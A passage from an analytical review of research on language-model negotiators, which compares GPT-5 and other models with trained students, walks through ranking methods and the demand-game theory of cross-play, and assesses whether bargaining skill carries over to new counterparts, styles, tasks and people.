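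In the first scenario, students sold a small property to GPT-5. The buyer's limit was $200,000 above the seller's, and only the price was negotiable. In the second, a take-home assignment, students played either the recruiter or the candidate and negotiated a job offer with seven terms, including salary, start date and location. Just before this assignment, they had a lesson on trading concessions across terms.

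GPT-5 negotiated some of the property sales with scaffolding (the extra tracking and planning steps) and the rest without it. In its private notes, it labeled its guesses about what the student valued as guesses, and it included a possible offer in its plan for each round. It had scaffolding in all of the job negotiations.

| Scenario | Deals compared | Students' share of the surplus | GPT-5's share |
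|---|---|---|---|
| Property, GPT-5 alone | 34 | 41.9% | 58.1% |
| Property, with scaffolding | 34 | 37.6% | 62.4% |
| Job offer, with scaffolding | 40 | 53.8% | 46.2% |

Across both versions of the property sale, the students averaged 39.7% of the surplus, with a 95% confidence interval of 35.5% to 44.2%. GPT-5's lead is therefore unlikely to be due to chance. The difference between GPT-5 with and without scaffolding could easily be due to chance.

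GPT-5's lead may not be due entirely to skill, because the students were always the sellers. When models haggled with each other over a contractor's quote, the player in one of the two roles got about 62% of the surplus when both were equally skilled. An advantage of that size in the property sale would account for GPT-5's entire lead. To check this, Zhu and colleagues would have needed students to play the buyer too, or pairs of students to play the same scenario.

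The students also had a reason to settle, because anyone who completed a deal, whatever its terms, could enter a $200 lottery. They had some reason to care about the terms too, since they would receive feedback and had to write an analysis of their own performance.

In the job negotiation, the students' lead was not statistically significant. The interval for their share runs from 44.5% to 62.9%, which is consistent with an even contest or a modest advantage for either side. GPT-5 was a strong opponent in this scenario, ranking first of 13 models when given scaffolding.

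About 92% of the negotiations in each scenario ended in a deal, and the table covers only those. Counting failed negotiations as zero would lower the averages in the property sale to about 37% for the students and 56% for GPT-5.

### Pairs of students and pairs of models

PieArena also compares pairs of students with pairs of models in another job negotiation. The 23 student pairs averaged 87.4% of the largest possible joint gain. Two copies of each model played the same scenario 20 times. The first two columns below count only completed deals, and the last counts failed negotiations as zero.

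| Model | Joint gain, alone (deals) | With scaffolding (deals) | Failures as zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 96.0% (19) | 97.0% (19) | 91% → 92% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 80.0% (19) | 90.3% (20) | 76% → 90% |
| Grok 3 | 85.4% (19) | 96.2% (15) | 81% → 72% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 75.4% (20) | 86.0% (12) | 75% → 52% |

Zhu and colleagues report that, with scaffolding, none of the 13 models did significantly worse than the students, which is true of completed deals. But scaffolding also made some models fail to reach a deal more often, and Gemini 2.5 Flash lost far more from failed negotiations than it gained from better deals. Some of these failures may be recording errors, because a deal counted only if both sides recorded identical terms. The students' scores are too close together for any of the 23 pairs to have scored zero.

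### How PieArena ranks the models

Zhu and colleagues also had the 13 models negotiate with each other and ranked them by the share of the surplus they took. A simple count of wins would treat a 51–49 split the same as a 95–5 split. Their method uses the share itself. When model i negotiates with model j, its expected share is

μ = 1 / (1 + e^−η), where η = (θᵢ − θⱼ) + γx + φ

Here θ is a model's skill, and x is +1 if model i speaks first and −1 if it speaks second. The method estimates γ, the effect of speaking first, and φ, the advantage of i's role in that scenario. It assumes that actual shares vary around μ according to a beta distribution, which allows only values between 0 and 1. The spread can differ between scenarios.

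The method then finds the values that make the full set of observed results most probable. The order of the negotiations therefore doesn't matter, unlike in Elo, the rating system best known from chess, which updates ratings after each game.

The ratings below are for models without scaffolding, with 95% intervals. Gemini 2.5 Flash is fixed at zero.

| Model | All scenarios | Price only | Several issues |
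|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.22 (0.13 to 0.32) | 0.46 (0.34 to 0.58) | 0.02 (−0.11 to 0.14) |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.13 (0.04 to 0.22) | 0.13 (0.00 to 0.25) | 0.15 (0.02 to 0.27) |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.01 (−0.08 to 0.10) | 0.10 (−0.03 to 0.22) | −0.04 (−0.16 to 0.08) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −0.04 (−0.14 to 0.05) | −0.32 (−0.44 to −0.20) | 0.18 (0.06 to 0.30) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.27 (−0.36 to −0.18) | −0.44 (−0.56 to −0.32) | −0.10 (−0.22 to 0.03) |

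When models bargain over price, GPT-5 is rated 0.78 above Claude Opus 4.5, which corresponds to a 69–31 split once the effects of role and speaking order cancel out. When they bargain over several issues, Opus has the highest rating of all 13 models and GPT-5 is fourth, so the overall ranking depends heavily on the mix of scenarios. Opus also did worse than the students when it negotiated with a copy of itself, so a model can be good at claiming value from others without being good at creating it.

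When equal players negotiated over price, the one who spoke first got 46% of the surplus, a slight disadvantage. Individual results varied widely. The method's predictions of the share were off by an average of 14 percentage points, compared with 17 for Elo, so one negotiation is weak evidence of which model is better.

The ranking doesn't include people. If neither role had an advantage in the property sale, the students' 39.7% would put them about 0.42 below GPT-5, close to Gemini 2.5 Flash's position on price. This comparison is rough because the models haggled over a different scenario.

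### What "MBA-level" would mean

Calling GPT-5 an MBA-level negotiator on this evidence would be imprecise, because only about half of the students who named their programme were taking an MBA. Most of the others were in different business programmes, and a few were outside business. All the students had a semester of negotiation training.

The students were not professional negotiators either. Zhu and colleagues cite a 2011 study in which professionals did not significantly outperform trained students, but they did not test any professionals. The label would also apply only to GPT-5, since the students faced no other model.

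The exercises left out much of what negotiators do at work. Every possible contract had a fixed value, so nobody had to find out what a client wanted. Only two parties took part, and they exchanged a few rounds of text with no later dealings to protect. Within those limits, GPT-5 was at least competitive with trained students. The 2017 agents were never tested against trained students.

### People and models trading chips separately

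*Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) is the largest parallel comparison here. It put 216 people in groups of three to trade coloured chips. Each player started with ten chips of each colour. Green chips were worth $0.50 to everyone, and every other colour had a private value between $0.10 and $1.00.

Players took turns proposing a swap, such as three blue chips for two green, and the other two accepted or refused. If both accepted, the software picked one of them at random for the trade. Players could not chat, and a game ended after nine proposals. People kept their gains from one of their two games as a bonus, on top of a $4 payment.

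The researchers then gave the same starting chips and values to separate groups of GPT-4o agents, Gemini 1.5 Pro agents and Bayesian agents. A Bayesian agent is a program written for this game that keeps a list of values the other players might have, removes those that conflict with their decisions, and proposes the swap with the highest expected gain for itself.

The Bayesian groups achieved 74% to 80% of the largest possible total gain, depending on the number of colours. People and GPT-4o achieved 54% to 69%, and Gemini 1.5 Pro achieved 42% to 45%. With three colours, GPT-4o reached 62% and people 59%, a negligible difference.

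However, the groups bargained very differently. People tended to offer about as many chips as they requested. The language models often offered more chips than they requested, sometimes five for one, and other models usually accepted. Bayesian agents requested more than they offered and were often refused.

Trading equal numbers of chips seems fair, but insisting on it can rule out trades that benefit both players. Suppose Ann values a blue chip at $0.60, Ben values it at $0.90, and both value a green chip at $0.50. If Ann swaps one blue chip for one green, she loses $0.10. If she swaps two blue for three green, she and Ben each gain $0.30.

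Generosity hurt the models in a different way, because an agent that gave away chips early sometimes couldn't take a better offer later. Qian and colleagues give the example of a player who gained $1.80 by giving up nine red chips. The next offer would have been worth $2.00, but it required ten red chips and the player had one left.

GPT-4o traded only with copies of itself, so the total gain doesn't show whether it concedes too much. If it does, it could gain less when trading with people. The Bayesian agents' lead might also shrink against people, since these agents accept any swap that gains them something, while people may refuse a small gain that seems unfair. Testing either possibility would require groups that include both people and agents.

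Both language models date from May 2024, so the finding about their style may not apply to current models, although a more recent comparison raises the same concern. Interlake Mecalux's *AI exhibits human-like bargaining behavior*, a vendor's web summary of research on supply contracts, warns that some counterparties may get better terms because models accept offers readily.

### How people and models respond to context and power

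Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Rationalis?*, compared how people and language models negotiated the sale of a house. The seller would accept no less than $225,000 and the buyer would pay no more than $235,000. The human results came from an existing dataset. For the models, the researchers ran 100 negotiations between copies of each of four small OpenAI models.

When people bargained with each other, the median price was $230,000, exactly halfway, whether they could talk or only exchange numbers. When the models could talk, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4o-mini settled at $225,000, o4-mini at $226,300 and GPT-4.1-nano at $228,500.

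To compare how the two sides moved, Shah and colleagues fitted an S-shaped curve to each side's offers:

y = d + b tanh(ax − c)

Here y is the offer at turn x, d is the offer at the curve's midpoint, b is half the total concession, a sets how quickly the offers change, and c sets when they change. The steep part of the curve lasts about 1.32/|a| turns. By this measure, human buyers made most of their concessions over a span of about two turns, in a negotiation that lasted between five and six. GPT-4.1-mini's buyers conceded steadily throughout. Fitting four parameters to a handful of offers is unreliable, so these figures are weaker evidence than the prices.

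The researchers then changed the models' bargaining power through their prompts. A strong seller had plenty of interest and no hurry, for example, and a weak buyer had small children and no other house in view. Some prompts also described the house and gave the prices of similar ones nearby. These are median prices when the models had those details and could talk:

| Model | Strong seller | Weak seller | Strong buyer | Weak buyer |
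|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | $232,500 | $232,500 | $230,000 | $233,800 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | $235,000 | $235,000 | $235,000 | $235,000 |
| GPT-4o-mini | $225,000 | $225,000 | $225,000 | $225,000 |
| o4-mini | $226,300 | $235,000 | $235,000 | $233,800 |

Two of the models did not respond to power. With o4-mini, a seller under pressure got $8,700 more than one with every advantage. GPT-4.1-mini responded sensibly to the buyer's position, by $3,800, but not to the seller's. Information about the house affected its prices more. Without that information, its median price was $225,000 in all four cases.

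Shah and colleagues conclude that people adapt to a situation and models do not, but no people played the versions with unequal power. The buyer prompts printed in the paper also give $225,000 as a target price, which is the seller's limit, so buyers that opened at that price may have been following instructions rather than failing to judge the situation. The four models were also small, even for 2025.

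### Bargaining with AI for real money

*The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (2026) tested whether people bargain differently when they think the other party is a machine. Players earned money and faced one opponent labelled AI and one labelled human. Those who made a two-player deal kept an average of 5.37 points with an AI-labelled partner and 5.26 with a human-labelled one.

In the main analysis of 3,495 results, the human label was associated with 0.18 fewer points (95% interval: 0.39 fewer to 0.03 more). The difference in payment was about 3.5 pence. Both differences could be due to chance, which suggests that the label has little effect on the terms of completed deals. The analysis doesn't show whether people avoid AI partners altogether, which could hurt an agent's owner more.

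People seem willing to punish a machine. Dolan (2026), in *We'll pay to get revenge on an algorithm*, reports experiments with more than 6,000 participants, who gave up their own money to retaliate against unfair machines as often as against unfair people. The 2017 trial left unclear whether people would still have walked away from a stubborn agent if they had known it was a program. These experiments make it more likely that they would have, although PieArena's students rarely failed to reach a deal.

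Companies already use AI to negotiate with suppliers. According to MHL News' *How AI Is Reshaping Supplier Negotiations*, Walmart's system agrees on restocking terms for frequently purchased, low-margin goods without human approval. This is evidence that Walmart trusts the system with routine deals. Researchers would need to randomly assign similar deals to the system and to human buyers to learn whether the system gets better terms, or what suppliers think of it.

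### Satisfaction and willingness to deal again

The best evidence on suppliers' reactions comes from simulated deals. In *Brave new procurement deals*, Herold, Heller and colleagues (2025) ran two laboratory experiments with business undergraduates and one online experiment with professional negotiators. The participants played suppliers, and the buyer was a chatbot based on ChatGPT that the researchers instructed to be either competitive or collaborative.

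The competitive chatbot won larger discounts and better payment terms, and finished sooner. But suppliers trusted the collaborative one more, were more satisfied with the outcome and were keener to deal with it again. Suppliers who faced the competitive chatbot also tended to copy its more insistent and intimidating language.

Whether a competitive agent's extra discount is worth it depends on how many deals suppliers make with each agent. In a made-up example, a competitive agent saves $8 per deal and a collaborative one saves $6. If suppliers stay with the collaborative agent for ten deals, it saves $60, and the competitive agent needs eight deals to save more. Herold and colleagues measured how much suppliers wanted to return but not whether they did, so their results can't show which agent would save more in total.

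PieArena shows a similar trade-off between models. GPT-5.2 read the transcripts and rated each side's suitability for repeat business. In deals over several issues, the better-rated side took a smaller share of the surplus, by 1.8 percentage points for a typical difference in rating. This is a correlation, and a model's rating is a poor substitute for asking the people involved.

AI can also assist people who are negotiating with each other. *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* (2026) tested this on pairs of people. Satisfaction with the agreement, rated on a seven-point scale, was 0.74 points higher than in a control group (95% interval 0.38 to 1.11). Participants also considered the agreement fairer and thought the other side was more satisfied. The comparison covers only the 319 people who reached an agreement and rated it, so it leaves out anyone who walked away.

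## Whether skill carries over to new counterparts

The 2017 agent that combined reinforcement learning with rollouts reached a deal in 94% of its negotiations with its training counterpart, but in 57% of those with people. Any agent that learns by negotiating could have this problem, because what works on one counterpart may fail with another. Agents that learn chess or Go by self-play are less likely to have it because of how those games work.

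### Why bargaining has no safe strategy

In a two-player game where one player's gain is always the other's loss, each player has a minimax strategy, which makes the worst possible result as good as it can be. In rock-paper-scissors, this means choosing among the three moves at random with equal probability. Wins and losses then balance out on average against any opponent, even one who is stronger or less familiar than those the player practiced against.

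Self-play suits purely competitive games because a copy of the agent can learn to exploit any weakness in the agent's strategy. Liao and colleagues note that self-play is theoretically guaranteed to find optimal strategies in some of these games, given a large enough model and enough computing power. The guarantee does not extend to games that also involve cooperation.

In bargaining, an agent that refuses every deal is sure to score zero, and no strategy guarantees more, because the counterpart can refuse too. Zero is a draw in the strictly competitive version of the item-division game, but it is the lowest possible score in the original version.

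The guarantee was also of little practical help to Liao and colleagues, because the strictly competitive version was the one where their self-play failed. In preliminary tests, the trained model failed to reach agreement in about 95% of its games with people.

The problem with bargaining is easier to see in a simpler game, where two parties have 10 points to divide and each names a demand without seeing the other's. If the demands add up to 10 or less, each party gets what it asked for. Otherwise both get nothing.

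Suppose an agent splits 10 points with a partner and scores zero if their demands total more than 10. Training against a partner that always asks for 3 teaches the agent to ask for 7, the best reply. If it then meets a partner that asks for 5, the demands total 12 and it scores zero. It would have learned to ask for 5 if it had trained with the second partner.

Both 7–3 and 5–5 are equilibria, meaning neither party can gain by changing only its own demand. In a game of pure conflict, two players can use strategies from different equilibria without either losing by it. Here, if one party asks for 7 and the other asks for 5, both get nothing, even though each demand belongs to an equilibrium.

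Training with a mixture of partners helps only if what works against that mixture also works against later partners. Suppose a partner asks for 3 with probability q and for 5 otherwise. A demand of 7 succeeds only when the partner asks for 3, so it earns 7q on average, while a demand of 5 always earns 5. Asking for 7 is better when q is above 5/7 (about 71%). An agent whose training partners ask for 3 in 80% of cases will therefore learn to ask for 7. If only half of its later partners ask for 3, it will average 3.5 points, when it could have earned 5 by asking for 5.

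### Cross-play and rankings

Cross-play means testing an agent with counterparts it was not trained with. The full result is a table of scores for every pairing. For three agents that always make the same demand, it looks like this:

| Agent asks for | Partner asks for 3 | Partner asks for 5 | Partner asks for 7 | Mostly 3s | Mostly 5s | Mostly 7s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
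| 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| 7 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 4.2 | 1.4 | 1.4 |

The last three columns give averages over pools in which 60% of partners make the named demand and 20% make each of the other two. The agent that asks for 7 wins in the first pool, the one that asks for 5 in the second and the one that asks for 3 in the third, although the agents are the same in all three. A single ranking corresponds to only one of these columns, so its order may depend on which partners the organisers chose. Project Deal, for example, measured the value of a stronger model in a market where every agent was a Claude model.

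A competition held in August 2026 provides evidence on whether skill carries over to new counterparts. In its bargaining game, two players take turns proposing how to divide a pot that loses value each round. The organisers score each result by its percentile among the results others achieved in the same position. *Beating the Pool, Not the Game* (Srivastava and Aqlan, 2026) describes an entrant that follows fixed rules and uses no language model. The entrant calculates what each side should get if both reason perfectly to the last round, then adjusts its demands to what the other entrants usually get.

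The adjustment matters because actual opponents may not play as perfect reasoning predicts. When the opponent has the last word, theory may give the agent less than 40% of the pot, yet many opponents settle for an even split. Srivastava and Aqlan replayed 4,000 of their agent's games with different rules. When the agent used only the theoretical calculation, without the rules they had fitted to actual play, its average rating fell by about 2,000 points, or 25 percentile points.

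Much of this drop depends on a model of how opponents would have answered offers they never received. In the replays where the logs determined every answer, the strategy that would be right against perfect opponents still did worse by 418 to 678 points, or 5 to 8 percentile points.

Luck affects such rankings too. Two copies of the agent used the same bargaining rules but finished the competition with bargaining ratings of 1987 and 2231.

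A new counterpart can be a different and perhaps stronger model, an agent that bargains in another style, or a person. The task can also be new. The evidence differs considerably between these cases.

### A different or stronger model

Liu and colleagues trained their buyer against an unmodified copy of Qwen3 30B, then tested it with other sellers. The table gives the average reward, with the deal rate in brackets, and includes GPT-5.4, which had no training in this game, for comparison.

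| Seller | Trained buyer | GPT-5.4 as buyer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, as in training | 0.766 (92.0%) | 0.402 (91.8%) |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.408 (75.0%) | 0.182 (91.4%) |
| Qwen3, begging | 0.695 (76.6%) | 0.380 (89.3%) |
| Qwen3, insulting | 0.499 (73.2%) | 0.227 (63.7%) |
| Qwen3, unyielding | 0.117 (40.0%) | 0.026 (6.6%) |

The trained buyer lost almost half of its reward when GPT-5.4 was the seller. Most of that loss is probably because GPT-5.4 is a tougher seller, since its own reward as a buyer also fell, by slightly more than half. But GPT-5.4 closed about as many deals with either seller, while the trained buyer's deal rate fell by 17 percentage points. The trained buyer seems to have held out for terms that its training partner would have accepted but GPT-5.4 would not, much like the agent that learned to ask for 7.

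The buyer still came out well ahead because its deals were so much better. Liu and colleagues conclude that it learned transferable strategies and did not merely exploit patterns in its training. The result supports the claim that it learned transferable strategies, but the fall in the deal rate suggests that it also learned to exploit some of those patterns.

The figures for this test need some care. Liu and colleagues define the share of the surplus over completed deals only, while the reward also counts failed talks, as zeros. With a quarter of talks failing, the share should be well above the reward. Their appendix gives 0.4081 for both, with the same standard error. There are two ways to resolve this:

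- If the reward is right, the buyer's share in completed deals was about 0.54.
- If the share is right, the reward was only about 0.31.

The other rows support the first reading. GPT-5.4 with its reasoning switched off has a listed share of 0.161 and went over budget in 1.6% of talks, with a full point deducted for each. Subtracting 0.016 from 0.161 gives 0.145, which is close to the listed reward of 0.146. This makes sense if the table's "share" column already counts failed talks as zeros. The trained buyer would still rank above GPT-5.4 on the less favourable reading, with a reward of 0.31 against about 0.17.

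Bergemann and colleagues tested their agents against OpenAI's o3-mini, which had no part in the training, and the gains from imitation carried over. In completed deals, the 8B buyer's share of the surplus rose from 11% to 36% against o3-mini and from 22% to 41% against GPT-4.1. When the buyer's budget was in the lowest fifth, its share against o3-mini rose from 2% to 32%. At that stage the agents had imitated only DeepSeek-R1's negotiations with itself, so GPT-4.1 was also new to them.

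The harm from imitation also carried over, as the 14B seller's deal rate with o3-mini fell from 95% to 41%. Reward training against GPT-4.1 then returned both measures to about their starting levels with either counterpart. Because there was no overall gain, the test could not measure whether gains transfer.

Tabacof and Joglekar planned their study around this question. They trained sellers against the buyers GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4-mini, then tested them against GPT-5.6-Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. The gains described earlier, such as 0.078 for the largest seller, were therefore measured against new counterparts.

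One of their smallest sellers, trained at ten times the original learning rate, gained 0.050 on average, but that average may hide a large difference between buyers. After training, it scored 0.175 more with the GPT buyer than with the Claude buyer, while the gap for the other sellers of that size was between 0.032 and 0.079. If its gap was in that range before training, it gained roughly 0.10 to 0.12 with the GPT buyer and nothing with the Claude buyer. If both test buyers had come from OpenAI, the researchers would have recorded a larger improvement. With only one test buyer from each company, though, they can't tell whether the difference comes from the company or the particular model.

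These results are fairly good evidence that part of what an agent learns survives a change of model. It is harder to say how much the agent loses. Liu and colleagues would need to train a second buyer directly against GPT-5.4 to see how much better than 0.408 it could do.

### A different style

Liu and colleagues created hostile sellers by adding a short paragraph to the prompt of the seller used in training. One version pleaded for a higher price, one used insults and threats, and one refused almost every offer. The trained buyer did better than GPT-5.4 against all three, but the comparison is less exact than the table suggests. The paper's main text lists GPT-5.4 at 0.126 against the insulting seller and −0.001 against the unyielding one, lower than the appendix figures used above. The trained buyer leads with either set of figures. The trained buyer's rewards are also very close to its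 listed shares even though many talks failed, so they are open to the same doubt as the 0.408.

The buyer can hardly be faulted for its low score against the unyielding seller, which was instructed to refuse. The buyer's 40% deal rate is more surprising, because no other buyer in the test got above about 8%. Persuasion might explain this, but the seller was still the model the buyer had trained against, only with new instructions, so the buyer may simply have learned what makes that model give in. Giving GPT-5.4 the same three sets of seller instructions would separate the effect of a change in the seller's style from the effect of the buyer's familiarity with the model.

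In 2023, Chawla and colleagues studied style with small networks of the 2017 type. They trained six agents, one for each combination of two rewards and three training partners. One reward was the agent's own score. The other, which they called fair, was that score minus three quarters of the difference between the two sides' scores. Under the fair reward, an 8–2 outcome is worth 8 − 0.75 × 6 = 3.5 to the side with 8 points, while a 6–6 outcome is worth 6. The partners were the usual imitation model, an agent that had learned to bargain hard, and one that had learned from the fair reward. Talks that reached 20 messages counted as failures.

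The researchers then had every agent negotiate with every other, 388 times per pairing. Agents trained to maximize their own score with an accommodating partner exploited the fair agents. When two of these exploitative agents met, they rarely compromised. They ran into the message limit and scored very low. The agent trained to maximize its own score against a hard bargainer did well with nearly everyone, and so did its counterparts. The pattern resembles the demand game, in which a demand of 7 succeeds against a modest demand but fails against another 7.

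These two studies give reasonable evidence that an agent can cope with a change in its counterpart's style, provided that its training penalized it for refusing to compromise. Both tested a narrow range of counterparts, since one study varied a paragraph of instructions and the other used partners that differed only in how they had been trained.

### A different task

The evidence on new tasks is the weakest. Liu and colleagues tested their buyer on products it had not seen, but haggling over an unfamiliar product is the same task. Tabacof and Joglekar went slightly further by training their sellers in eight kinds of business negotiation and testing them on a ninth, the sale of a used car. That sale had new terms but the same bargaining structure.

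In the car negotiations, only two of the eight trained sellers did clearly better than their untrained versions, by 0.032 and 0.059. Each seller had only 128 negotiations, too few to detect small gains reliably. The researchers had planned to double that number if the results were imprecise, which they were, but dropped the extra tests because of the cost. It is therefore unclear whether the other six had learned anything that applied to cars.

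None of these studies trained an agent to haggle over a price and then tested it on dividing items such as books and hats. The PieArena ratings give some reason to doubt that the skill would carry over, because Claude Opus 4.5 ranked first in negotiations over several issues but not in those over price alone.

### People

Liao and colleagues ran the main test of whether the skill a language model learns in self-play carries over to people. They recruited 60 workers on Mechanical Turk and collected 1,175 conversations. The workers earned most of their pay from a bonus for each point scored ($0.20 in the original version of the game), so a refusal cost them money.

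| Version | Score with a copy | Score with people | Deals with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original rules | 0.4 → 5.8 | 0.8 → 4.9 | 13.3% → 76.5% |
| Cooperative | 0.7 → 12.1 | 4.6 → 11.6 | 32.7% → 64.0% |

Most of the improvement carried over, but it consisted of reaching deals more often. Under the original rules, dividing the score by the deal rate gives about 6.0 points per deal with people before training and 6.4 after. Liao and colleagues also measured the correlation between training rounds and the score with people, which was 0.29 over all games and −0.04 over games that ended in a deal. Following the rules and keeping track of the items are useful with any counterpart. The experiment can't show whether tactics carry over, because the model learned few of them.

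A model's score against a copy of itself was also a poor guide to its score with people. In one experiment, researchers had GPT-3.5 imitate successful games that GPT-4 had played with itself, then trained it further through self-play. Between the second and third rounds, its score with a copy slipped from 5.8 to 5.6, while its score with people fell from 5.8 to 3.6.

Chawla and colleagues also tested their six agents with people, in just under 100 conversations per agent. The scores below count failed talks as zeros.

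| Agent's reward | Training partner | Agent's score | Person's score | Talks without a deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own score | Imitation model | 5.58 | 4.70 | 19.8% |
| Own score | Hard bargainer | 5.90 | 6.18 | 9.7% |
| Own score | Fair agent | 5.20 | 4.59 | 24.4% |
| Fair | Imitation model | 5.99 | 5.72 | 5.2% |
| Fair | Hard bargainer | 5.80 | 5.59 | 5.2% |
| Fair | Fair agent | 6.04 | 5.87 | 6.0% |

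The first two rows show the earlier comparison, in which a tougher training partner halved the share of failed talks. Training with the fair agent led to the most failures, presumably because that agent was so easy to exploit.

The agent in the second row had the highest combined score for the two sides, and on that measure it is superior to the other five, as Chawla and colleagues call it. But the agents' own scores did not differ significantly, and the second row's 5.90 is not the highest. The people gained most from the better training. On this evidence, an owner who cares only about the agent's own score has little reason to prefer one agent to another.

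There is good evidence that an agent can learn to reach agreements with people, but little evidence that it can learn to get better terms from them. The evidence is also old, coming from GPT-3.5 and smaller networks. The studies that used rewards to train newer models to get better terms tested them only with other language models.

### Knowing what the counterpart wants

An agent that could work out during the conversation what kind of counterpart it was facing would not need to have met every kind in training. In the demand game, it would ask for 7 after recognising a partner that wants 3, and for 5 after recognising one that wants 5. To do this, the agent must be able both to infer what the other side wants and to act on that inference.

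Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, tested the second ability by giving agents the information directly. Two copies of Qwen3 235B negotiated ten terms of a car sale, including price, model, warranty and delivery date. In some negotiations, one or both sides received a ranked list of the other's priorities, with advice on how to use it for their own gain. The scores below run from 0, the point at which a party would walk away, to 1, its ideal contract. Each row represents 100 negotiations, but the scores cover only those that ended in a deal.

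| Who received the list | Buyer's score | Seller's score | Talks without a deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 13% |
| Buyer | 0.666 | 0.440 | 12% |
| Seller | 0.719 | 0.402 | 22% |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 14% |

When only the seller had the list, the buyer did better in completed deals and the seller did slightly worse. If failed talks are counted as zeros, the buyer's average stays at about 0.56, while the seller's falls from 0.39 to 0.31. The seller's loss in completed deals and the rise in failed talks are both small enough to be chance, but there is no sign under either way of counting that the list helped the seller. A repeat with DeepSeek-R1 gave a similar result, with the buyer gaining 0.070 and the seller losing 0.016.

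Informed agents usually named the other side's priorities correctly in their written reasoning, so the sellers had not overlooked the list. But the sellers tended to move their offers towards what the buyer wanted without asking for anything in return. When the two sides preferred different options on terms such as the interior or the warranty, the buyer got the option it preferred in 63% to 91% of cases. Sellers who conceded on the model or the interior sold for about the same price as sellers who didn't. The final price was much more closely related to the first price named than to how much either side cared about price.

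Cosentino and colleagues then required both agents to write down, before each offer, something to concede and something to demand in return. This did not bring the deals any closer to Pareto-optimal. In one negotiation, the buyer offered a 15% down payment in exchange for a $7,000 trade-in allowance. The seller responded by offering free accessories in exchange for cutting the allowance to $5,000, which undid the buyer's proposal even though each proposal was sensible on its own.

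The experiment provides less evidence about inference, because the informed agents' prompts listed the other side's priorities. Agents without the list did guess those priorities better than chance. However, in *Who Should Know What?*, a newer model, GPT-6 Sol, did use exact knowledge of the other side's values to claim more for itself in a simpler trade with two goods, so the failure to exploit such knowledge may be specific to particular models or to negotiations with many terms.

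Training with many kinds of partner might teach both abilities at once, because the agent would score well only if it adapted. Chawla and colleagues tried this with their small networks and found that training became unstable when the partner kept changing. They suspect that conversations in the item-division game are too short for the agent to tell what kind of partner it has. Bergemann and colleagues recommend varied training partners for language models too, to keep the models from learning just one partner's habits. Tabacof and Joglekar trained their sellers with two partners, but both were GPT models, and they trained no sellers with a single partner for comparison.
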